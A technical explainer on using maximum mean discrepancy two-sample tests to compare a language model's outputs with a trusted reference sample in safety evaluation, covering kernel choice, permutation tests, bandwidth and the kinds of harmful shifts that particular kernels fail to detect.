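# Maximum mean discrepancy in safety evaluation: how the kernel decides which differences are detected

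## Comparing a model's outputs with a reference sample

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An analyst can estimate it from samples alone, and its value depends on the kernel, a similarity function that the analyst chooses. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account and applies MMD to data from neuroscience and bioinformatics and to matching database fields. Researchers have since applied it to language models. An evaluator who trusts one version of a model can compare a new version's outputs with the trusted version's to check whether anything has changed. Whether this comparison detects the changes that matter for safety depends largely on the kernel.

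Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the software that runs it normally picks a reply at random according to those probabilities. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model as a function from an input to a distribution over output sequences, and notes that nobody can access that distribution directly because the number of possible outputs soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, Meta's open model, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a typical long reply of 250 tokens. The number of possible replies of that length has more than 1,200 digits. Someone who has the weights can still compute the probability of any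 single reply, but someone who uses the model through an API (a paid connection to a model on another company's servers) often gets only the replies.

This randomness affects safety behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) and five random seeds. Another language model, acting as judge, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Some of that variation comes from the changes in temperature and some from noise in the judge, but with the temperature held at 1.0 and only five draws per prompt, roughly 12 to 24% of prompts still received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals,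 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. A single reply to a prompt like that is almost no use as evidence, so the evaluator needs to compare distributions of replies using only samples from them.

The reference distribution is the distribution of outputs that the evaluator compares the tested model's outputs with. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Llama models serve the weights that Meta released, so the auditor ran those weights to produce the reference outputs. To check whether a service has changed over time, an auditor can instead use the service's earlier outputs as the reference. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases closer to safety work. In one, a regulator has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only through an API. In the other, a company continues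 to fine-tune a model after it has passed safety evaluations. In both cases the reference is the version that passed, though that version may still have faults.

### Kernels, features and distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outputs x and y are. It must equal the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some feature map φ, a function that turns an output into a list of numbers (its features). The inner product is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. For example, if φ lists how often each word occurs in a reply, the kernel is large for two replies that use the same words a lot. The Gaussian kernel, probably the most common choice for data that are already vectors, is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. Its feature list is infinitely long, but every calculation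 below needs only k.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(x)], where E stands for the average over outputs x from P. The MMD between P and Q is the distance between the two mean embeddings:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Two distributions with the same average features therefore have an MMD of zero, whatever else about them differs. (Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if this happens only when the distributions are identical.)

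In practice people mostly work with the square. The squared distance between two vectors a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, and the inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, so the features drop out:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, put it in words: MMD compares average similarity within each distribution with average similarity across the two. (Terminology varies, annoyingly. Gao and colleagues give the name "MMD" to the squared distance, so anyone who compares figures between papers should check which one they have.)

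With outputs x₁, …, xₘ from the reference and y₁, …, yₙ from the tested model, the usual estimator replaces each average with a sample average:

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs that match an output with itself. These self-pairs have a high kernel value whatever the distribution, so including them pushes the estimate up. Without them the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the true MMD². A single estimate can still be negative, although the true value cannot. A tutorial, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2026), gives an example with the samples {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 3} and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The estimate is 0.087 with the self-pairs and −0.346 without them. The second estimate is negative because both samples contain 0 and 1, so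 the cross-pairs include two exact matches, while the sums within each sample exclude theirs. These samples are very small, but slightly negative estimates are normal at any sample size when the two distributions are the same or nearly so.

An evaluator normally has many prompts, and a reply about tax law shouldn't count as different from a reply about chemistry merely because the questions differed. Gao and colleagues handle this by setting the kernel to zero for any two outputs that answer different prompts. The MMD then compares only replies to the same prompt, and if every prompt is equally frequent, the overall MMD² is proportional to the average of the per-prompt MMD² values.

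The word "maximum" comes from a second definition, equivalent to the first. Take a function f that gives every output a number, and compare its average under P with its average under Q. MMD is the largest gap that any allowed function achieves, where the allowed functions are the weighted sums of the kernel's features whose weight vector has length at most 1. The winning weights point straight along μ_P − μ_Q, which is why the largest gap equals the distance between the mean embeddings. Gretton and colleagues call the winner the witness function. Up to a scaling constant, its value at an output t is

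w(t) = E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)]

The witness function w(t) is the average similarity of an output t to the reference outputs minus its average similarity to the tested model's outputs. The tested model produces more outputs like t than the reference does where w(t) is strongly negative, and fewer where it is positive. Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, so comparing means or variances would not distinguish them. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

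For text, where w can't be plotted as a curve, an evaluator can compute w for every output in both samples, sort the outputs by it, and read those with the highest and lowest values. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) similarly suggests judging generative models by looking at the samples where the witness is highest and lowest. This is useful because MMD² alone is a single number that doesn't show which outputs produced it.

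### Three kinds of output

Suppose, for example, that a judge sorts every output into one of three categories (refusals, safe help and harmful help), and that the kernel is 1 for two outputs in the same category and 0 otherwise. The feature map puts a 1 in the slot for the output's category and a 0 in the other two. The mean embedding is then the list of each category's share of the outputs, and MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the model's shares and the reference sample's, as Gretton and colleagues show for any finite set of categories.

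| | Refusals | Safe help | Harmful help | MMD² from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |

For model A the sum is 0² + 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. For model B it is 0.10² + 0.10² + 0² = 0.02. The formula with average similarities gives the same value for model B. Two reference outputs fall in the same category with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two of model B's outputs with probability 0.50, and a reference output and one of model B's with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

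Model B's difference from the reference scores 100 times higher than Model A's, even though only Model A's is harmful. Model B refuses slightly less often and gives safe help instead, which many people would consider an improvement. Model A gives harmful help in one of every hundred outputs, which the reference never does. At a million outputs a day, that is ten thousand harmful outputs.

The gap between the scores comes partly from the size of the shifts. Model B moves ten percentage points of its outputs and model A moves one, and squaring turns that factor of ten into a hundred. (Without the square, the MMDs are about 0.14 and 0.014.) The kernel also matters. The same-category kernel treats every swap between categories equally, so a model that moved one point from refusals to safe help would also score 0.0002, the same as model A. MMD with this kernel correctly places model B further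 from the reference, but it doesn't measure which model is more dangerous.

The witness function shows this difference somewhat better than MMD² does. For model A it is 0 at refusals, 0.01 at safe help and −0.01 at harmful help, so with exact shares the harmful outputs are at the bottom of the sorted list, even though MMD² looks negligible. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) generalizes this to a population in which a small share ε of the data comes from a new source. As ε falls, the squared discrepancy shrinks in proportion to ε², while the witness shrinks only in proportion to ε.

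Evaluators do something close to sorting replies into three bins. Larsen's judge labelled 83.1% of the pooled replies from Llama 3.1 8B as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as compliance. These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, though. On the two models that both of Larsen's judges labelled, the judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, and disagreement on about 11% is a lot of noise when the change being measured is one point. Using the same judge for both samples helps if its mistakes are equally common in each.

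### The permutation test

Two samples from the very same model will almost never give an estimate of exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a threshold above which an estimate counts as a real difference. A two-sample test is a procedure that decides, from two samples, whether they came from different distributions. It can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none of the kind it is meant to find, and the evaluator caps it in advance at a level α, most often 0.05. Power is the probability that the test reports a difference that does exist, or, in the wording of *B-tests* (2013), of "correctly rejecting the null hypothesis", the null hypothesis being that the two distributions are equal. (The sentence that defines power in Gretton and colleagues' paper has a slip in it and describes the opposite outcome.)

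The right threshold depends on the two distributions, which nobody knows. The permutation test gets around this by building the threshold out of the samples themselves:

1. Collect outputs from the reference and from the tested model on the same prompts, and compute the MMD² estimate.
2. Pool all the outputs and shuffle the labels "reference" and "tested" among them, keeping the two group sizes as they were.
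3. Compute the MMD² estimate again for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) puts the usual number of shuffles, B, between 100 and 1,000.
5. Rank the original estimate together with the B shuffled ones, and report a difference if the original exceeds the threshold.

*MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) sets that threshold at the ⌈α(B + 1)⌉-th largest value, with the original included in the ranking. For 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 50th largest of 1,000 values. Many analysts instead report the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles whose estimate equals or exceeds the original. The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. The p-value therefore can't be zero, which is the point made in the title of *Permutation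 p-values should never be zero* (2016). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling works because the labels are arbitrary if the two distributions are identical. Any reordering of the pooled outputs was then as likely as the one that occurred (statisticians say that the outputs are exchangeable), so the original split is just one more random split, and its MMD lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) stresses that this cap on false positives holds exactly for finite samples, without a large-sample approximation.

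Exchangeability needs some care when there are several prompts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same-category kernel to check which model is behind an API by looking at the tools it picks. They wrote 20 task templates, each offering several tools that do the same job, and collected 50 responses per template from each model. Two responses count as similar only if both the template and the chosen tool match. They shuffled responses only within each template, so that every shuffled group kept the same mix of tasks and a difference between tasks couldn't be mistaken for a difference between models. With 1,000 shuffles, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models from a pool of 36, and gave no false positives in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Their estimate includes self-pairs, but this doesn't affect the test because the biased and unbiased versions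 rank the shuffles in the same order when sample sizes are equal.

The evaluator chooses α but not the power, which varies with the sample size, the kernel and the particular difference. Gao and colleagues measured power by simulation, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, they tried to detect models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save on computing). Median power was 77.4%, but it was much lower against fp16, the mildest reduction in precision. They set their thresholds by drawing extra samples from the reference rather than by shuffling, and they say shuffling can reduce power somewhat.

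No choice of kernel lets a test reliably detect every difference from a fixed number of outputs. Gretton and colleagues give the example of drawing m² outputs from a distribution P and letting Q be the distribution that picks one of those m² at random. P and Q can be very different, since Q can only repeat items from a fixed list. But more than half the time, a sample of m outputs from Q will contain no repeats, and it is then a genuine sample from P, so no test can tell the two apart. Any guarantee about power at a fixed sample size therefore has to assume something about what sort of difference to expect, and a test that finds no difference has not shown that two models are the same.

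Models A and B show how much power can vary under a single kernel. With 1,000 outputs from each side and α = 0.05, a normal approximation puts the test's power above 99% against model B but at only about 6% against model A, barely more than the 5% false alarm rate for a model identical to the reference. The gap between the two refusal shares varies by chance by about two percentage points from one pair of samples to the next, so model A's one-point change is too small to stand out from that variation. Yet the sample from model A would contain about ten harmful outputs and the reference sample none, a difference that simply counting them would reveal.

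## Differences a kernel cannot see at all

Model A's harmful outputs did change the MMD, but by too little to detect with 1,000 outputs. With some kernels, the MMD between two different distributions can be exactly zero, and then collecting more outputs doesn't help detect the difference.

To see how this happens, note that many kernels for complicated data work in two steps. A function T turns each output into something simpler, such as a judge's label or a list of numbers, and a second kernel κ compares the results, so that k(x, y) = κ(T(x), T(y)). Write T(P) for the distribution of T(x) when x comes from P, and T(Q) for the distribution of T(y) when y comes from Q. Then

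MMD_k(P, Q) = MMD_κ(T(P), T(Q))

The proof is a single substitution. For the kernel k, the formula with average similarities reads

MMD²_k(P, Q) = E[κ(T(x), T(x′))] + E[κ(T(y), T(y′))] − 2E[κ(T(x), T(y))]

With u = T(x) and v = T(y), the right-hand side equals E[κ(u, u′)] + E[κ(v, v′)] − 2E[κ(u, v)], because drawing x from P and applying T is the same as drawing u from T(P). This is the squared MMD between T(P) and T(Q) under κ. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) gives the same proof for data that are whole curves. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) relies on the identity in reinforcement learning, where T shrinks a future reward and adds the present one.

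If T(P) and T(Q) are the same distribution, the MMD is therefore zero, whatever T discards. The estimate from samples also depends on the outputs only through T, and so does every shuffled estimate in the permutation test. The test therefore reports a difference with probability at most α, as it would for two identical models, however many outputs the evaluator has. For example, if T is the number of words in a reply, the test cannot distinguish a model that writes recipes from one that writes threats with the same distribution of lengths.

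### Means, covariances and everything else

*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) works through several kernels on vectors. A constant kernel, k(x, y) = C, is the least useful because its MMD² is C + C − 2C = 0 for every pair of distributions. The linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, uses the vector itself as its features, so its MMD is the distance between the two distributions' means. The quadratic kernel, (1 + x·y)², adds products of pairs of coordinates to the features, so its MMD is zero whenever the two distributions have the same means and covariances (how much the coordinates vary, separately and together). A Gaussian kernel's MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

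A single number per reply is enough to show the difference. Suppose a judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and half the reference replies score 0 and half score 0.3. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is also 0.15. Here are two models that differ from this reference:

| | Scores | MMD², linear | MMD², quadratic | MMD², Gaussian (bandwidth 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 85% at 0, 15% at 1 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.28 |
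| Model D | 90% at 0.1, 10% at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The columns have different scales, so they can be compared only on whether a value is zero. Model C gives the worst possible reply 15% of the time, but its other replies are harmless enough to keep its mean at 0.15, the same as the reference's, so the linear kernel's MMD is zero. Model D matches the reference in mean and variance, although a tenth of its replies score twice as high as anything in the reference.

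Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, used medical images to create a situation like model C's. They tested whether two treatments lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Under one treatment, every image got a faint artificial abnormality. Under the other, a minority got one at full strength and the rest got none. The average image was the same under both treatments. Across ten versions of the experiment, with 1,500 images each, a test with a linear kernel on the pixels reported a difference 4.4 to 5.6% of the time, which is just its false positive rate. A test with a kernel trained on part of the data had power of about 90% or more in nine of the ten versions.

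*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) remarks that linear and polynomial kernels are popular in language processing even though neither is characteristic. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare texts that a model has turned into vectors, is a linear kernel on vectors scaled to length 1. An evaluator who uses it as the kernel compares only the averages of the two samples' scaled vectors.

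### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

By Sriperumbudur and colleagues' definition, a bounded kernel is characteristic to a set of distributions if, for every P and Q in the set, MMD(P, Q) = 0 exactly when P = Q. Without further qualification, "characteristic" means that the set contains every probability distribution on the space where the kernel operates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists the Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels as characteristic on vectors of any fixed length. (Gao and colleagues use the word "universal" instead. Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, show that universality is a stronger condition, which also covers measures with negative weights.)

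A Fourier transform splits a distribution into waves of different frequencies. For any continuous, bounded kernel that depends only on x − y, MMD² is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' waves at each frequency, and the kernel's own Fourier transform gives the weights. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that such a kernel is characteristic exactly when no range of frequencies has zero weight. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because it gives every frequency a positive weight. The sinc kernel, sin(σ(x − y))/(x − y), gives no weight to frequencies above σ, so two distributions that differ only at those frequencies have an MMD of zero.

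This guarantee rules out an MMD of exactly zero between different distributions, but the MMD can still be far too small to detect. In one of Leman and colleagues' ten image experiments, a test with a standard Gaussian kernel on the pixels had power of 5.1%, no better than with the linear kernel. The guarantee also applies only to the objects the kernel compares, which may not be the model's outputs.

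### A kernel that responds only to harm

It is possible to go to the opposite extreme and discard everything except harm. Let h(x) be 1 if output x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let

k(x, y) = h(x) · h(y)

The harm-indicator kernel is 1 when both outputs are harmful and 0 otherwise. Its only feature is h(x), which is 1 when output x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The average of h(x) over a distribution is the harm rate, so the MMD is the absolute difference between the two distributions' harm rates.

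Of the three output categories from before, model A produces harmful help 1% of the time and the reference never does, so model A's MMD² is 0.01² = 0.0001. Model B, which only replaces some refusals with safe help, has an MMD² of 0. The same-category kernel ranked the models in the opposite order, giving 0.0002 for model A and 0.02 for model B.

Model A's score is lower than before, but with 1,000 outputs from each side, the test's power against it rises from about 6% to about 93%, because random variation in refusals and safe help no longer enters the estimate. Six harmful outputs from model A and none from the reference are enough for the test to report a difference, since a shuffle would put all six in the same group only about 3% of the time. The test never reports a difference for model B, because every kernel value is zero.

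Gao and colleagues describe a kernel similar to this one, whose only feature is whether a reply passes an automatic correctness check. The test then compares only the two models' accuracies. They consider this a weakness because two models with equal accuracy can differ in many other ways. That criticism is fair for their purpose, which is to find out whether a company serves the right weights. In a safety check, ignoring those other differences can be an advantage, provided that h captures the harm the evaluator cares about.

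If a model replaces its occasional rude replies with equally frequent instructions for making a weapon, its harm rate doesn't change and the MMD remains zero. In practice h is a judge's verdict, so a harmful reply that the judge labels safe counts as safe, however many such replies the evaluator collects. And since the MMD is an absolute difference, a model whose harm rate has fallen by one percentage point also scores 0.0001, so the evaluator has to check which sample has the higher harm rate.

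### Different texts with the same embedding

Evaluators often compare texts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic on these vectors, so by the identity above, an MMD of zero means that the two models produce the same distribution of vectors, but not necessarily the same distribution of texts.

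A characteristic kernel on embedding vectors can distinguish any two distributions over texts if no two texts share a vector. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (Miyazaki and Uematsu, 2025) establishes a general "pullback principle", under which a characteristic kernel stays characteristic when a one-to-one map is applied before it. A single collision breaks the guarantee. If texts a and b have the same embedding, the MMD between a model that always writes a and a model that always writes b is zero.

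In an appendix on their text experiments, Leman and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding is "not guaranteed to be injective" (one-to-one), so a Gaussian kernel on it might not detect every difference between the original texts. They give no example of two different texts with the same embedding, but truncation can easily produce one. Embedding models accept a limited number of tokens, and some software cuts off the rest without warning, so two long replies that differ only in their last paragraph can get identical vectors.

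One remedy is to add a second kernel that is characteristic on the texts themselves. The MMD² of a weighted sum of two kernels is the same weighted sum of their MMD² values, neither of which can be negative, so the combined kernel is characteristic as long as the second has positive weight. Leman and colleagues build this safeguard into the kernels they train. In their experiments, though, the minimum weight is 10⁻⁹. At that weight, a difference that only the second kernel detects would add almost nothing to the MMD², so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the formal guarantee.

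### Wanted and unwanted blindness

Discarding information can help a kernel detect a difference. In one of Leman and colleagues' experiments, a language model added two sentences describing a good, neutral or bad outcome to real clinical notes, and the mix of outcomes differed between the two treatments. The Gaussian kernel's power was 5.8% when each note was represented as its sequence of token numbers, which keeps every detail of the wording, and 89.4% when it was represented as an embedding. The notes differed in many ways unrelated to the treatment, and the embedding presumably discarded many of those differences.

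A kernel used for a safety check should be unable to detect some differences. A new version of a model will phrase things differently and use more or fewer bullet points, and a test sensitive to all such changes will report a difference almost every time. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code for just 42 training steps, their token-matching test detected the change more than half the time, even in continuations of Wikipedia articles. That result is useful to an auditor checking for altered weights, but it doesn't show whether the model's safety changed. When outputs are lists of measurements, an evaluator can choose which ones to ignore. Mitsuzawa and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel with a separate weight for each variable, and a variable with weight zero drops out of the comparison. Reply length could be excluded this way.

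An embedding can also change little when a single word reverses a sentence's meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have embeddings with high cosine similarity, because embedding methods learn what words mean from the words around them. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed to rate a sentence's negation as clearly less similar to it than a paraphrase. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that models that embed text and audio together placed a negated request at least as close to its opposite as to its paraphrase.

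The vector may still encode the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in a model that embeds text and images together, adding "not" moves the text's vector by 31% of its length, in a broadly similar direction whatever the concept. A Gaussian kernel on such vectors would register the change, though perhaps weakly.

A linear kernel could still miss a "not" that moves from one sentence to another. Suppose that adding "not" shifted every sentence's embedding by exactly the same vector. Half the reference replies say that mixing bleach with ammonia is not safe, and half say that mixing vinegar with baking soda is safe. The tested model's replies have the "not" in the second sentence instead of the first, so they describe a mixture that gives off toxic gas as safe. The average embedding is unchanged, so the MMD is zero. With real embeddings, the shifts are only similar, so the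 MMD would be small instead of zero.

Quantities have the same problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that "blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg" and "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg" are almost the same sentence, though the second describes a patient in danger. They tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question than the wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measures whether similarity follows the meaning of a number, and two different numbers probably still get slightly different vectors. But a kernel on embeddings relies on this similarity, so it may be barely sensitive to the difference between a safe dose of a drug and a lethal one if they differ by a single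 digit.

So what would it take for a kernel to encode a safety property such as harm? A reasonable minimum is that the MMD can't be zero while the harm rates differ. (Ideally it would also be zero whenever the harm rates match. The harm-indicator kernel meets both conditions, while the same-category kernel fails the second, as its score for model B shows.) The minimum holds if some weighted sum of the kernel's features reproduces h, that is, if h(x) = w·φ(x) + c for some list of weights w and some constant c. Averaging this over each distribution and subtracting gives a difference in harm rates of w·(μ_P − μ_Q). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

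|difference in harm rates| ≤ ‖w‖ · MMD(P, Q)

If no such weights exist, and the list of possible outputs is finite, there are always two distributions with the same average features but different harm rates.

The length of w matters as much as its existence. It is 1 for both the harm-indicator kernel and the same-category kernel. For the first, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and for the second, the inequality for model A is 0.01 ≤ 0.014. The kernel that is 1 for two identical texts and 0 otherwise is characteristic on texts, so it meets the minimum requirement for harm and for every other property of a text. But its weights have to pick out each harmful text individually, and if harmful texts are a small minority, the shortest w that does this has a length of roughly the square root of their number. With so many possible replies, even a tiny MMD is compatible with a large rise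 in harm.

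## Differences a kernel sees only with many samples

With a characteristic kernel, a test based on MMD is consistent, meaning that its power to detect any fixed difference rises to 1 as the number of outputs grows. This is a weak recommendation because any sensible test is consistent, as Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines (2008) point out in *Testing for Homogeneity with Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*. Song (2026) notes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that a characteristic kernel guarantees that a difference is identifiable, but not that the test has the power to detect it from a given number of outputs.

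A kernel may need a very large number of samples to detect a difference. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. They construct such pairs by making the distributions differ only at a high enough frequency. Whether 1,000 outputs are enough to detect a difference therefore depends on its shape as well as its size.

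### A weight for every feature

For a given kernel and reference distribution P, there is a list of functions ψ₁, ψ₂, … (the eigenfunctions) and a list of positive numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … (the eigenvalues) such that

MMD²(P, Q) = Σⱼ λⱼ · (E[ψⱼ(y)] − E[ψⱼ(x)])²

with x drawn from P and y from Q. Each ψⱼ gives every output a number. Over the reference outputs, these functions all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so they start out equal, and the eigenvalues do all the weighting. Cheng, Cloninger and Coifman (2017), in *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels*, read the formula this way, with the eigenfunctions as features and the eigenvalues as the weights that combine them.

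A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but their weights, the kernel's eigenvalues, add up to at most 1, so no more than ten can reach 0.1. The largest weights go to features that vary slowly. For example, if the reference is a one-dimensional normal distribution and the bandwidth is the median distance between two draws, the first three eigenvalues are about 0.24, 0.13 and 0.04. The first eigenfunction separates high values from low ones, the second separates the middle from the two ends, and the third changes sign three times. Later eigenfunctions oscillate faster and have less weight.

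If we drop the eigenvalues from the sum, we get the χ² distance, which is the average over the reference of the squared relative difference in density. Balasubramanian, Li and Yuan (2017), in *On the Optimality of Kernel-Embedding Based Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, use it to work out how much sensitivity the MMD test loses because of the unequal weights. They assume a sample of n outputs and an exactly known reference, and ask how large the χ² distance must be before a test reliably detects even the hardest difference to detect in a class of smooth differences. For the MMD test, this detectable distance shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. They then modify the kernel to make the weights more even. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², the modified test needs only about 2.4 times as many outputs to halve the detectable distance, and no test can improve on that rate.

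Harchaoui and colleagues tested how well MMD detects individual features. They compared the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 with a distribution that added a single wave to its flat density. As the sample grew, they made the wave shallower in proportion to 1/√n, so that the power would settle at a limit instead of climbing to 1 for every wave. Their kernel's eigenvalues fall with the fourth power of the frequency. The MMD test had high power when the wave was the first component, but they report that its power "tumbles down" for the fifth and ninth. For waves whose frequency rises with the sample size, its power was no better than its false positive rate. Their own statistic, which evens out the weights much as Balasubramanian and colleagues' does, kept some power against the higher components when its tuning constant was low enough.

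### Frequency and bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel gives every frequency some weight, but high frequencies get very little. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, give a formula for the weighted sum over frequencies, which for outputs that are single numbers is

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ s(ω) · |Φ_P(ω) − Φ_Q(ω)|² dω, where s(ω) is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2)

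Here Φ_P(ω), the average of exp(iωx) over P, is P's component at frequency ω. The weight s(ω) is a bell curve centred on zero with width 1/σ, so doubling the bandwidth σ halves the range of frequencies that get appreciable weight.

Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 10, and the reference's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Model E's scores follow the same distribution shifted up to a mean of 5.21. Model F's scores have the reference's mean and standard deviation, but their distribution has a ripple that makes scores near whole numbers 30% more common than in the reference and scores near halves 30% less common. Both models are at a χ² distance of 0.045 from the reference, but model E's difference is broad and model F's is narrow.

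The table also gives each MMD² in units of chance variation. One unit is the standard deviation of the estimate when both samples of 1,000 outputs come from the reference. A test with a 5% false positive rate has a threshold between 1.6 and 2 units.

| Bandwidth | Model E: MMD² | Model E: units | Model F: MMD² | Model F: units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 2.6 | 0.0026 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.0084 | 10.7 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
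| 5 | 0.0016 | 15.5 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 |

The middle bandwidth, 0.95, is the median distance between two reference scores. At that bandwidth, model E is easy to detect, but model F is practically undetectable because its MMD² would reach two units only with about 14 million outputs from each side. Yet counting the scores within a quarter of a point of a whole number would clearly distinguish model F from the reference with 1,000 scores from each side. About 60% of model F's scores fall in that range, compared with 50% of the reference's.

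A bandwidth that is too narrow also makes differences harder to detect. At a bandwidth of 0.1, model E's difference drops from 10.7 units to 2.6, because the kernel puts much of its weight on fine features that are the same in both distributions and add only noise. Cheng and colleagues compare choosing a bandwidth to choosing the bin size for a histogram. Very small bins are mostly empty, so their counts are noisy, and very large bins hide any difference that lies within a single bin.

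### The median heuristic

Most analysts set the bandwidth with the median heuristic rather than tuning it to a particular difference. They pool the two samples, compute the distance between every pair of outputs, and use the median distance (or, in some papers, the median divided by √2). Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) explain the heuristic's appeal in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, every output becomes similar only to itself, and as it grows without limit, all outputs become equally similar. In both limits the kernel values contain no information about the data, so a bandwidth in the middle of the observed distances seems a reasonable compromise.

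The median heuristic usually works well for shifts in the mean. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the heuristic sets the squared bandwidth to roughly twice the variance of the data, summed over all coordinates. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) finds that power against a shift in the mean stops depending on the bandwidth once the squared bandwidth is at least of that order, and that smaller bandwidths typically do worse. Model E shows the same pattern in the table, where bandwidths of 0.95 and 5 perform similarly. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared the heuristic with five fixed bandwidths on samples of 200 to 2,000. The heuristic's power was broadly competitive with that of the best fixed bandwidth, while the smallest and largest bandwidths,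 0.1 and 10, had noticeably less.

The median heuristic suits other differences less well. Garreau and colleagues worked out which bandwidth gives the test the most power for two one-dimensional normal distributions. The heuristic's bandwidth was nearly the same as this one when the distributions differed only in their means, and by a large amount. It was too large when only the variances differed, although this reduced power only slightly for small changes in variance. They suspect that the heuristic is generally a poor choice when the two distributions are not well separated.

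The outputs of two versions of the same model are unlikely to be well separated. Even if a small share of the outputs are failures, almost every pair in the pooled sample consists of two ordinary replies, so the median distance measures how much ordinary replies vary in topic, length and style. It is unrelated to the distance between a harmful reply and the harmless reply it replaced, which may be much smaller than the median.

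### A change in spread alone

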